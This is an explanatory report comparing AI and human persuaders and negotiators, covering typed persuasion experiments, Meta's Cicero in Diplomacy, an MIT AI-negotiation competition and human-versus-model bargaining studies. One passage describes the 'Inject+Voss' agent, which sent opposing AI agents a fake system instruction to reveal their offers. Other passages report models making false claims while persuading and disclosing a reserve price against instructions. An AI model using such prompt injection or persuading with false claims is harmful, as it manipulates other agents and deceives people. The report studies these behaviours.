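Such rules make a good speech in an impromptu round stronger evidence of what a person can do alone, so a researcher who wanted unaided human speakers to compare with an AI could reasonably recruit them from these rounds. The rules may not be aimed at AI in particular, since organisers would have reason to adopt them just to prevent distraction and ordinary internet searches.

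Prepared rounds are harder to protect. WSDC lets teams bring any prepared research to these rounds as long as it is on paper, and a printed page looks the same whether a student or a chatbot drafted it. The debater still has to deliver the argument and answer an opponent who may not respond as expected.

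## AI against expert persuaders in text conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested whether persuaders could change the minds of the people they were talking to, which a good record in debate doesn't show. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which 6,923 persuadees took part in 18,978 typed conversations. Some talked to AI and others to one of 295 human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The team preregistered all four experiments, filing their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure of success afterwards.

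### How a conversation worked

The persuadees came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned about £12 an hour. In the first three experiments, they gave their opinion of a British policy proposal worded to include its main drawback. One proposal was to raise the state pension age, even if more people in demanding jobs would then work into their late 60s. Others concerned the monarchy, assisted suicide and the return of museum objects such as the Parthenon Marbles. A persuadee's score was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100.

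The software then paired each persuadee at random with an AI or a human and did not reveal which. The two took turns typing. The persuadee could leave after the second turn, and the conversation ended after ten turns or if either side did nothing for four minutes. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards the persuadee answered the three questions again.

People's ratings can change between the first and second time they are asked, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. To allow for this, some persuadees instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. This is called an active control because the comparison group also has a conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, after adjusting for where people started. Suppose persuadees who began at 50 ended at 60 on average, while similar people in the control group ended at 52.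 The effect would be 8 percentage points (pp) rather than 10.

Everyone had to type their own messages, because the platform disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using chatbot text. This also kept the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers, as people who persuade by text for a living can. They also could not start typing until their partner's reply had arrived. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have slowed the human side down, which matters because speed seems to explain much of AI's lead.

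The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first three experiments, all of them had instructions to persuade by supplying information, a strategy that came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults, each time using one of eight prompts chosen at random. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible moved attitudes by 8.3 pp. Telling it to present plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 pp, which was 27% more and the largest effect of any prompt. Prompts to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views at length before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

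### AI's lead over each group

The table lists the four groups of human persuaders, with their effect on attitudes and AI's lead over them. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate roughly how far chance could have moved each result.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Notice of the issues | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
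| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

In every row, the last two columns add up to about 13 pp, which is AI's own effect.

The random laypeople were ordinary Prolific users, and the best tenth of them earned an extra £10. To find stronger amateurs, the team first held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The team invited about the top tenth to the main experiment. These amateurs were clearly more persuasive than the random group, but their advantage over that group was less than a third of AI's.

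All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They voted on which proposals they could argue most persuasively, and the other human groups then argued the same ones. They had about eight hours of paid research and five practice conversations. On top of their hourly pay, they earned a bonus for each conversation based on how their persuasiveness compared with AI's. Matching AI would have earned them £15 a conversation, but they averaged about £8.50. The four best performers won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

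The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received no bonus per conversation, but they competed for the same prizes and their hourly pay was much higher.

The debaters did only 1.1 percentage points better than the amateurs from the tournament, and the canvassers did slightly worse than those amateurs, though chance could account for either difference. Debaters train to impress judges by speaking, and canvassers also practise mostly by speaking. Here both had to type to a stranger, so the experiment may not have tested them at what they do best.

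An average can hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each debater was. The first two experiments produced 318 estimates, with 43 debaters counted twice because they came back for a second attempt. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, against 13.9 pp for AI in those experiments. Each debater held only about 20 conversations, so luck could greatly raise a score, and the statistical model corrects for this by pulling extreme scores towards the group's average. Without that correction, three of the 318 scores were significantly higher than AI's, but about 16 would have been by luck if every debater had been as good as AI. It is therefore unlikely that anyone in these groups could reliably beat AI, though someone elsewhere might.

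AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 percentage points. Its lead was larger among people who disagreed at the start. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, compared with 3.7 points at the 75th, probably partly because people who already agree have less room to move. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

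Go and chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so human persuaders might too. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their past conversations, see how far each one had moved the persuadee, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Until then they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were.

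The debaters learned something from this. Their messages became 19% longer and they used more facts. But their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement may have been luck. AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 pp. Its lead over the same group of experts had been 6.0 pp in the first experiment, when Hackenburg and colleagues compared them only with the AI conversations from that experiment. (The 4.6 pp in the table comes from a comparison with AI across three experiments.)

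The paper concludes that training does not appear to close the gap. That fairly describes the effect of eight hours of coaching, but the debaters had spent an average of 8.9 years learning to win competitive debates. Nobody knows what a year of practice on real persuadees, with regular feedback, would do.

The AI normally answered in less than a second and wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about 95 seconds and wrote 54 words. The AI therefore had a far greater throughput, the amount of language that a speaker or writer delivers in a given time. To find out how much this mattered, the team also added a constrained AI, which had to keep to the message length and reply time of human writers, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds.

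Delaying the replies was easy, but the models were bad at keeping to a word limit. Some regularly wrote too much and others too little. The team therefore set a new target for each model every day, using this formula:

new target = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

"Share collected" is the proportion of the planned conversations the model has already had. If a model has averaged 60 words per message over the first 40% of its conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. If it averages 45 words from then on, its overall average will be 51. Individual messages could still be longer or shorter.

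When held to a human pace, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, who were the best human group (a difference of 0.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI did 4.2 percentage points better than the constrained version, so the constraint removed its whole lead over the debaters.

The debaters might deserve slightly less credit for the tie because, after coaching, they wrote about 61 words per message while the AI had to stay near 51. But the AI had the advantage of never getting tired or running out of things to say. The tie doesn't show a human edge, since it took a deliberate handicap to bring the AI down to the level of experts who had prepared for weeks. People who want to win an argument by text have no reason to impose that handicap on their own AI.

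### Does AI win because it supplies more facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput helps mainly by letting AI give people more information. They measured this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. A figure for a policy's cost counts because someone could look it up, but "this is a matter of basic fairness" does not. They used software to find the claims in each message and check them against the web.

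The researchers' reasoning starts with the constrained AI, which was less persuasive. Its shorter, slower messages contained about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. If the lack of facts made it less persuasive, persuadees should have noticed a difference mainly in how informative it was, and their ratings fit this. Scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much people learned each fell by about 11.8 percentage points, while scores for feeling understood and for enjoying the conversation fell by only a little more than half as much. Persuadees also found the constrained AI more human.

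Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, those that used more claims were more persuasive. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). The relationship was about equally strong among the human groups alone (0.89) and the versions of AI alone (0.90). The scale is logarithmic, so each doubling of claims goes with the same gain in persuasion, whether from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40.

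Finally, the team compared AI with people while adjusting for the number of claims. If AI had some other advantage, such as better phrasing, it should still have come out ahead. The remaining difference was about 1 percentage point and not statistically significant, so other explanations could account for little of AI's advantage.

These results agree, but they don't prove that more claims cause more persuasion, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random. Constraining the AI changed the length of its messages, the wait for them and the number of claims together. The R² of 0.89 is high, but it describes the averages of a few groups, only four of them human, and the groups that used more facts were also better selected or better prepared. Cause and effect may also be reversed in some conversations, since a persuadee who is already warming to the argument may stay longer and hear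 more claims.

The debaters' own figures suggest that facts aren't the whole story. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. That is far below the constrained AI's 12, yet the two were equally persuasive. On a logarithmic scale, 12 lies nearly halfway between 4.6 and 37:

- from 4.6 to 12: ln(12 ÷ 4.6) ≈ 0.96
- from 4.6 to 37: ln(37 ÷ 4.6) ≈ 2.08
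- share of the distance: 0.96 ÷ 2.08 ≈ 46%

If only the number of claims mattered, constrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters by 46% of 4.1, or about 1.9 pp, but it didn't beat them at all. This is weak evidence because the claim counts are approximate. It may mean that good human persuaders are more persuasive per fact than AI, and lose because they have time for so few facts.

The 2025 experiments provide better evidence that information itself persuades, because they assigned prompts to the AIs at random. Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompts that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. From these results, the researchers predicted that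 AI could overtake even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so much information almost instantly. However, the correlation across prompts was uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. A prompt that asks for facts may also change the tone and structure of a reply.

The advice to use facts doesn't suit every model either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information prompt to four other models, which argued about immigration or the minimum wage with American participants. They measured the change in the share of people who took the AI's side. Overall, the information prompt did no better than a plain one, and with GPT-4.1 it did considerably worse, shifting the share by 12.7 percentage points instead of 17.1. So the GPT models in the 2026 contest with experts might have done better with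 different instructions, in which case AI's lead over people could be larger than measured.

In the 2025 experiments, the researchers' automated checks rated 81% of the AI's checkable claims as more accurate than not. But the methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time with the information prompt and 78% with the others.

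When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones had no detectable effect on persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Accuracy seems to have had little to do with success, which would be worrying in a negotiation, where believing a false claim can cost a buyer money.

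### Donations, and opinions months later

Saying that one agrees with a policy is easier than acting on it. Earlier research by some of the same team also gave reason to doubt that presenting many facts would change behaviour, because it had found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice. The people being persuaded each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Half the conversations lasted ten minutes or more.

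People who talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than people who talked to a canvasser, or nearly 15 pence more each, according to the revised paper of November 2026. The lead was 10.8 points in the first version, from June. In both versions, the AI comfortably beat professionals who knew the cause well.

In the June analysis, AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and got larger gifts from those who gave. Persuadees also rated the AI higher on every question about what might have moved them to give, including questions about emotion and concrete plans to donate, although its instructions mentioned only the facts. They even found it more empathetic, which may surprise readers who expect warmth to give people an advantage. However, canvassers have few of their usual ways of showing warmth in a typed chat.

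Most of the effect on opinions disappeared with time. In September 2026, the team invited everyone back for a follow-up survey. The median time since the conversation was five months in the canvassers' study and ten months in the other policy experiments. AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 pp and the human persuaders' effect to 0.4 pp. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after 4.5 months. The team had not preregistered the follow-up, which makes it weaker evidence than the main results.

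So about a seventh of the AI's original effect remained. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so a gradual decline over the following months is plausible. How much this decline matters depends on how long the persuader needs the effect to last. A political party that talks to voters in January and needs their support in November gains very little. The decline matters less to a salesperson or fundraiser, who only needs people to stay convinced until they sign or donate.

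### Strangers, small stakes and a willing audience

Hackenburg and colleagues narrowed their paper's claims between June and November. They originally titled it *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and in the closing paragraph they called AI a more capable "conversational persuader" than the best people they could recruit. In the revised version, they added "text-based" to both the title and the closing claim, and limited the comparison to the experts they tested. Adding "text-based" was justified because none of the conversations they tested were spoken.

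The people in these conversations were also strangers who would never hear from each other again, so the human persuaders had no existing trust to draw on. According to the revised paper, AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. For example, a family doctor who recommends a vaccine can rely on the trust she has built with her patients over years, without citing many facts.

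The people being persuaded also did not know whether they were talking to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive, but a label on a message is a milder test than knowing throughout a conversation that one is talking to an AI.

The persuadees were paid to be there, which guaranteed the persuader some attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that real audiences rarely give it. He cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterms whose chatbots texted voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. He concludes that AI's persuasive power in experiments does not carry over to the real world.

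His evidence supports a more limited conclusion. Much of it concerns AI-generated advertisements and fake social media accounts, which don't hold the kind of conversations the experiments tested. And an hour is more than four times as long as the median conversation in those experiments, so the campaign's difficulty was getting a reply. This is a serious obstacle to winning elections by chatbot, but it matters less in a negotiation, because someone trying to sell a house or settle a lawsuit has a good reason to read the other side's messages.

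The stakes were small too. Changing one's mind about the state pension age in an anonymous survey has no personal consequences, and nobody could lose more than £1 in the donation experiment. People may look harder for flaws in an argument when their savings are at risk. Closer scrutiny might weaken AI's advantage if its claims are wrong, or strengthen it if they are right and the human persuader makes fewer correct claims.

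No professional negotiators took part, and the task would have given them little chance to use their skills. The persuadees had no reservation value to protect, and the persuaders had nothing to trade. Neither side could make a counter-offer or threaten to deal with someone else.

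## Bargaining in text: Diplomacy, prices and contracts

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for supply centres, the regions that count as points. Before each turn they exchange private messages, and then everyone moves at once. One player's armies can support another's, so anyone who wants to expand needs allies. But promises are not binding, and an ally may attack instead.

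In 2022, Meta announced that a program called Cicero could play Diplomacy against people in ordinary written English and usually do better than they did. Cicero predates the language models that beat expert persuaders, but it remains one of the clearest cases of an AI beating people at a game based on negotiation.

### How Cicero played

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe two main parts. A planning module decided what Cicero should do, and a dialogue model wrote messages to suit the plan. The dialogue model was small by today's standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, and had learned from the messages in 40,408 games between people. Each time Cicero sent or received a message, it went through roughly these steps:

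1. The planning module predicted what the other players would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose the moves that would serve Cicero best against those predictions.
3. For the player Cicero was writing to, it considered the moves that player might plausibly make and picked the ones most useful to Cicero.
4. It passed both sets of moves, together called an "intent", to the dialogue model, which wrote a message to fit them.
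5. Filters threw out messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or seemed likely to leave Cicero worse off.

The predictions had to allow for both habit and self-interest. The planner assumed that each player was trying to maximise this quantity:

expected result − λ × distance from what people usually do

The estimate of "what people usually do" came from human games and took the conversation into account. The larger the number λ, the more closely the planner's predictions follow what people typically do after such a conversation, rather than what would benefit each player most. In one example, Cicero is playing France and suggests to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its armies on the coast.

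Cicero generally told its partners the moves it really planned to make. This helped them cooperate, but could warn a victim where Cicero would attack. One of the filters therefore estimated how each possible message would affect Cicero's prospects and blocked messages that revealed too much.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Users of the website were told in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Cicero's 82 opponents were not told that they were playing an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

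### Did Cicero win by talking?

A good score could come from good diplomacy or good moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in 24 new games. They paid people at least $70 a game, and this time the players knew that a computer was taking part.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats. If Cicero had been no better than the people, its copies would still have won about 14 games. Cicero also held more supply centres than people who played the same countries. As Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 centres and people with 1.0, although as Italy the two were nearly level.

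To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to enter their planned moves before any discussion. An attempt at persuasion succeeded if a player then made a move that someone else had suggested and that was not in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero, although the more successful player of the game, succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts.

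The gap may partly reflect distrust, as some players may have turned down suggestions from Cicero that they would have accepted from a person. Players could usually tell which opponents were Cicero by the end of a game, and they judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. By the researchers' automated count, however, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to one another. People also lied more often to Cicero, by their own account. They marked as lies 5.3% of their messages to Cicero (273 of roughly 5,150) and 2.0% of their messages to one another (45 of about 2,280). Nobody measured persuasion in the 2022 games, where opponents had less reason to suspect a machine.

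In another 180 games, all seven players were copies of Cicero, and only three could send messages. Some of these three used full English, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best of these arrangements earned 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Talk might matter more against people, but together the two sets of games suggest that Cicero won mainly through strategy. This fits the hypothesis, drawn from the fictional scenes, that leverage matters more than talk, since a player with well-placed armies can offer and threaten more.

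### The MIT competition

Much of the later research has AIs negotiate with each other, which is far cheaper than recruiting people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then negotiated 180,098 times. Some negotiations were only over the price of a piece of furniture. Others covered the terms of a rental contract or a job, where trading one issue for another could increase the deal's total value to the two sides.

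The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance, so an agent could be high in both. Warmth meant friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant firmness in pursuing one's own.

Warm agents reached more deals and earned more for themselves across all negotiations. In contract negotiations that ended in a deal, however, they earned fewer points, so their overall advantage came from having fewer impasses. Dominant agents got better terms when they closed a deal, but they tended to have longer conversations, which were more likely to end in impasse.

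In an invented example, a warm agent sells nine bicycles out of ten with an average surplus of £9 per sale, and a dominant agent sells six out of ten with an average surplus of £12. The dominant agent has the higher average across completed sales, but across all ten attempts the warm agent averages £8.10 and the dominant one £7.20.

An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to be ruthless and to care only about winning. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that its opponents often walked away, which left it with little value. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible. It did well on both counts. Jared Curhan, who led the research with Michelle Vaccaro, doubts that warmth always matters this much. In an interview with Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, he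 pointed out that someone with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however rudely the other side behaves.

The competition did not assign warmth at random, so some of the apparent benefit of warmth may come from other differences between the instructions. For example, people who made their agents friendly may also have prepared them more carefully.

The competition cannot show whether AI negotiates better than people. Both sides of every price negotiation were AI, so any gain for one agent was a loss for the other, and the average share would have been half however skilled the agents were. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only negotiations between AIs and recommend experiments that randomly assign people to human or AI opponents.

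Some of the winning tactics would also fail against people. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from opening to final, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Many AI agents are trained to follow instructions, which makes them vulnerable to this trick, known as prompt injection. A person selling a car would probably refuse to answer. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% on its opponents' ratings of the experience.

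Results between AIs also depend on the instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a 2026 study of 2,160 supply-chain negotiations by nine models, treats each side's share of the surplus as the product of a particular set of prompts, not as a fixed trait of the model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, people told a Claude agent what they wanted to sell, at what price and in what style, and the agents haggled with one another. In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model. Comparing the models can show whether a better agent gets its owner a better deal, but not how either agent would do against the owner.

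Such experiments could still help plan a fair contest. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, suggest running many AI negotiations to find promising combinations of warmth and dominance, then using smaller human samples to correct for differences. They say the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to other people.

### People against language models

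In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain for money in real time, either with one another or with an agent based on one of OpenAI's GPT models. Each pair had to divide 100 points. The first player proposed a split. If the second player refused, they could make a counter-offer, and if that failed too, the first player made a final offer. If they never agreed, both got nothing. Each participant played ten rounds with changing opponents and roles, and was paid for one round, chosen at random, at 40 yen a point.

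Delay was expensive. At each new stage, the first player's points kept 60% of their value and the second player's only 40%. If both cared only about money, they could work out the result by starting from the end:

- Final stage: the second player gets nothing by refusing, so the first can claim all 100 points. After two delays they are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.
- Middle stage: the second player must match that 36. He offers 60 points, worth 60 × 0.6 = 36, and keeps 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
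- Opening stage: the first player therefore needs to offer only 16 and can keep 84.

Real people often reject such offers as unfair, even when they end up with less as a result. Suppose the second player refuses 16 and then gets an even split in the middle stage. His 50 points are worth 20, slightly more than he turned down, while the first player gets 30 instead of 84, so the joint surplus falls from 100 to 50. A first player who expects this has good reason to offer more than 16.

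Fu and colleagues found no significant difference in how soon people reached agreement with a person or with the AI. People made more generous offers to other people than to the AI, but were about equally willing to accept an unfair offer from either. In a further version, where the AI's earnings could go to another participant, people reached agreement with it sooner and accepted more of its unfair offers, but their own offers were not significantly more generous.

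The first player had an advantage in every version, and a larger one when a person faced the AI, so much of a player's success depended on who moved first. The experiment shows that people treat an AI less generously, which could raise their share if the AI accepts. But being less generous does not necessarily mean negotiating well, and players had little room for eloquence because they exchanged offers rather than arguments.

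Chen and Huang (2026), whose work Fu and colleagues summarise, tested more closely who gets the better terms. People acting as retailers negotiated with AI suppliers over the wholesale price and quantity of goods. In most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between people. The AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. This one combination of conditions is weak evidence that people need free conversation to negotiate as well as AI.

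An AI may do better or worse in a negotiation when people know it is a machine. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. In another, by Shen and Jin, people moved their counter-offers less when dealing with an algorithm because they thought its offers were better informed. An AI might lose deals because people resent it, or get better terms because they assume it knows the market. A contest that hides the AI's identity would not measure either effect.

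In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested people and AI separately on the same task. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each member valued differently. The 216 human participants were paid $4 plus their gains from one of two games, or about $12 on average. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the highest possible joint surplus and the language models up to 62%.

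Those similar totals came from different behaviour. People proposed trades that looked fairer but were refused more often. GPT-4o made cautious offers that left a lot for the other side, and the other AIs usually accepted them. In a mixed group, a demanding person might have taken advantage of that caution, or might have lost out by refusing too many trades. No person traded with an AI in the experiment, so we can't tell which would have happened.

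So AI has no general lead over people in text bargaining like the one it has in text persuasion. Cicero beat people at Diplomacy, but it used a specialised planner, and Chen and Huang found that AI and people mostly did about equally well. Several of these studies also used models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may bargain better, and if they do, people would already be further behind when bargaining moves from text to speech.

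### How a persuasive agent strikes a bad deal

A seller who reveals the lowest price she will accept may lose most of her gain from the sale, however well she argues. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares people with language models in a price negotiation. The people usually settled near the middle of the price range. Several of OpenAI's smaller models, acting as sellers, often disclosed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

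Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that giving AI negotiators information about what the other side wanted did not reliably get them better deals either. The agents understood the information early and accurately, but they often gave the other side something it valued without asking for enough in return. Their final terms also depended heavily on the opening offers.

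In the bicycle sale, the buyer agreed to wait until Sunday in return for £3 off the price. An AI buyer that noticed the seller's wish and granted it without asking for a discount would still pay £95. Its surplus would be £4 instead of £7, and the seller's would be £21 instead of £18. The joint surplus is £25 either way, so a measure of cooperation would not reveal the mistake.

A negotiator also has to know when to refuse. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) includes cases in which the two sides' limits do not overlap, so the right result is no deal. An agent that always agreed would reach a deal in every such case but lose money for its owner. Refusal matters even when a good deal is possible, because an opponent who knows the agent will eventually accept has no reason to improve an offer.

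Now suppose the bicycle's owner leaves the sale to an AI, with the same limits of £80 for her and £100 for the buyer. The AI describes the frame, the brakes and the craftsman so well that the buyer becomes willing to pay £120. In a persuasion experiment, this would count as a clear success. Then the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take. The AI tells him £80, he offers £82, and the AI accepts, even though he would have paid up to £120.

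The seller gains £2 out of a joint surplus that is now £40, or 5%, compared with three-quarters in the original sale at £95.

The AI has doubled the joint surplus and given nearly all of it to the buyer. If the owner had said almost nothing about the bicycle, kept quiet about the shop's £80 and refused to go below £95, she would have made £13 more.

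## What changes when people deal with each other by text, telephone, video or in person

Long before AI could hold a conversation, researchers gave pairs of people the same bargaining task and had some pairs meet or talk while others wrote to each other. No AI took part, so the results are evidence only about whether people do better in speech than in text.

Whether one channel is better than another depends on which outcome is measured. A channel may change how much the parties gain in total, how they divide that gain, or how they feel about each other afterwards. It often changes only one of these.

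### More deals, and quicker ones

For *The Role of Digital Channels in Predicting Objective and Subjective Negotiation Outcomes*, Raveendhran, Kim and Ryu had 126 pairs of business students negotiate a job offer in 2020. Some pairs used Zoom's video and the others used only its text chat. In each pair, one student played the recruiter and the other the candidate, and each had a private list of how many points every possible term was worth.

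They had eight issues to settle. On salary and start date, one side's gain was the other's loss. Four others, including the bonus and insurance, each mattered to both sides but more to one, so they could give way on one issue in return for another, as the bicycle's buyer and seller traded a later handover for a lower price. On the last two, both sides wanted the same thing.

Among pairs that reached a deal, video made no clear difference to how well people found the good trades, although Raveendhran and colleagues had expected it to help. The average was 5,915 points by text and 6,050 by video in the first experiment, and 5,490 and 5,804 in the second. In a further analysis of both experiments, the results were about ten times more likely if the channel had no effect on points than if it had one.

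But those averages leave out the pairs that never agreed. There were 17 of these by text and only 4 by video, which the paper mentions in footnotes. The published averages imply that 64 pairs typed and 62 used video, so about 27% of the text pairs failed, compared with 6% of the video pairs. Counting a failed negotiation as zero points changes the picture:

| | Average in completed deals | Average over everyone |
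|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,734 | 4,211 |
| Video | 5,931 | 5,548 |

Scoring failures as zero increases video's advantage from 3% to 32%. Zero is too harsh for a candidate who has another offer, but any reasonable penalty for failure would favour video. The conclusion that the channel affects only people's impressions therefore seems too strong.

In Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues' *Language of Bargaining* (2023), people bargained over the price of a house that was worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. In one round they talked over Zoom with their cameras off. In the other, they had a new partner and could send only numbers. Pairs who talked reached a deal in 97.2% of 178 negotiations, compared with 90.0% of 230 for pairs who sent numbers. Talking also cut the average time from 9.5 minutes to 6.5.

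The average price was almost identical, at $229,800 for people who talked and $229,900 for people who exchanged only numbers. But the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the prices varied, was $3,100 for those who talked and $10,400 for those who didn't. If every price had fallen between the seller's and buyer's valuations, the standard deviation could not have exceeded $5,000, half the width of that range. So some people who exchanged only numbers must have bought for more than the house was worth to them, or sold for less. Talking seems to have protected people from such deals.

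We can't attribute this to voice, though, because the silent pairs couldn't exchange words either. Pairs who communicated by typing might have done just as well.

*Communication architecture affects gender differences in negotiation* (Greenberg and Petrie, 2025) included typed conversation. In the study, 462 students took part in 924 negotiations over the price of an imaginary good. The good was worth between $45 and $55 to the buyer and cost the seller between $10 and $20, and each knew only their own figure. Each pair had five minutes to agree. After three minutes, the buyer's value fell by $1 every 20 seconds and the seller's cost rose at the same rate.

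| Channel | Seconds to agree | Words used | Took over three minutes | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 77 | 162 | 2.5% | $17.57 |
| Voice | 83 | 134 | 4.5% | $17.40 |
| Disguised voice | 93 | 134 | 4.7% | $17.36 |
| Chat with photo | 118 | 44 | 16.2% | $17.09 |
| Chat | 127 | 43 | 18.9% | $16.41 |

A sixth group could both talk and type but did almost all its bargaining aloud. Only 15 of the 924 negotiations ended without a deal, so typing did not cause the failures it had caused with the job offer. Greenberg and Petrie's task had a single issue and an obvious compromise near the middle, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree.

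Speech let these people communicate faster. A pair typed about 20 words a minute between them but spoke about 127 a minute by video, roughly six times as many. Speed is where people trail AI furthest when both write.

Saying more earned the pairs little extra money. A pair that agreed within three minutes divided the whole surplus whatever they said, so a channel could raise average earnings only by preventing delay. By a rough calculation, delay explains 30 to 50 cents of the $1.16 difference between chat and video. Most of the rest must come from chance differences in the values the computer drew.

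Seeing the other party sometimes helps negotiators settle sooner, even when nobody speaks. In *Rapport in Conflict Resolution*, Drolet and Morris (2000) had 67 pairs of business students play a union and a management during a strike. On each simulated day, each side silently made a written wage offer. Some pairs faced each other, while others sat side by side and were told not to look at each other. After the second day, each further day of the strike cost both sides money. Pairs who faced each other settled after an average of 8.2 days, compared with 12.9 for those who sat side by side.

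Those students knew that the two sides had a good working relationship, but the effect can reverse when the parties are hostile. Kellogg Insight's *Sight Over Sound* describes a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. It found that being able to see and hear each other made no difference to negotiators who already wanted to cooperate, and led to worse agreements when the parties had a bitter history or were out for themselves. It helped people with no strong inclination either way.

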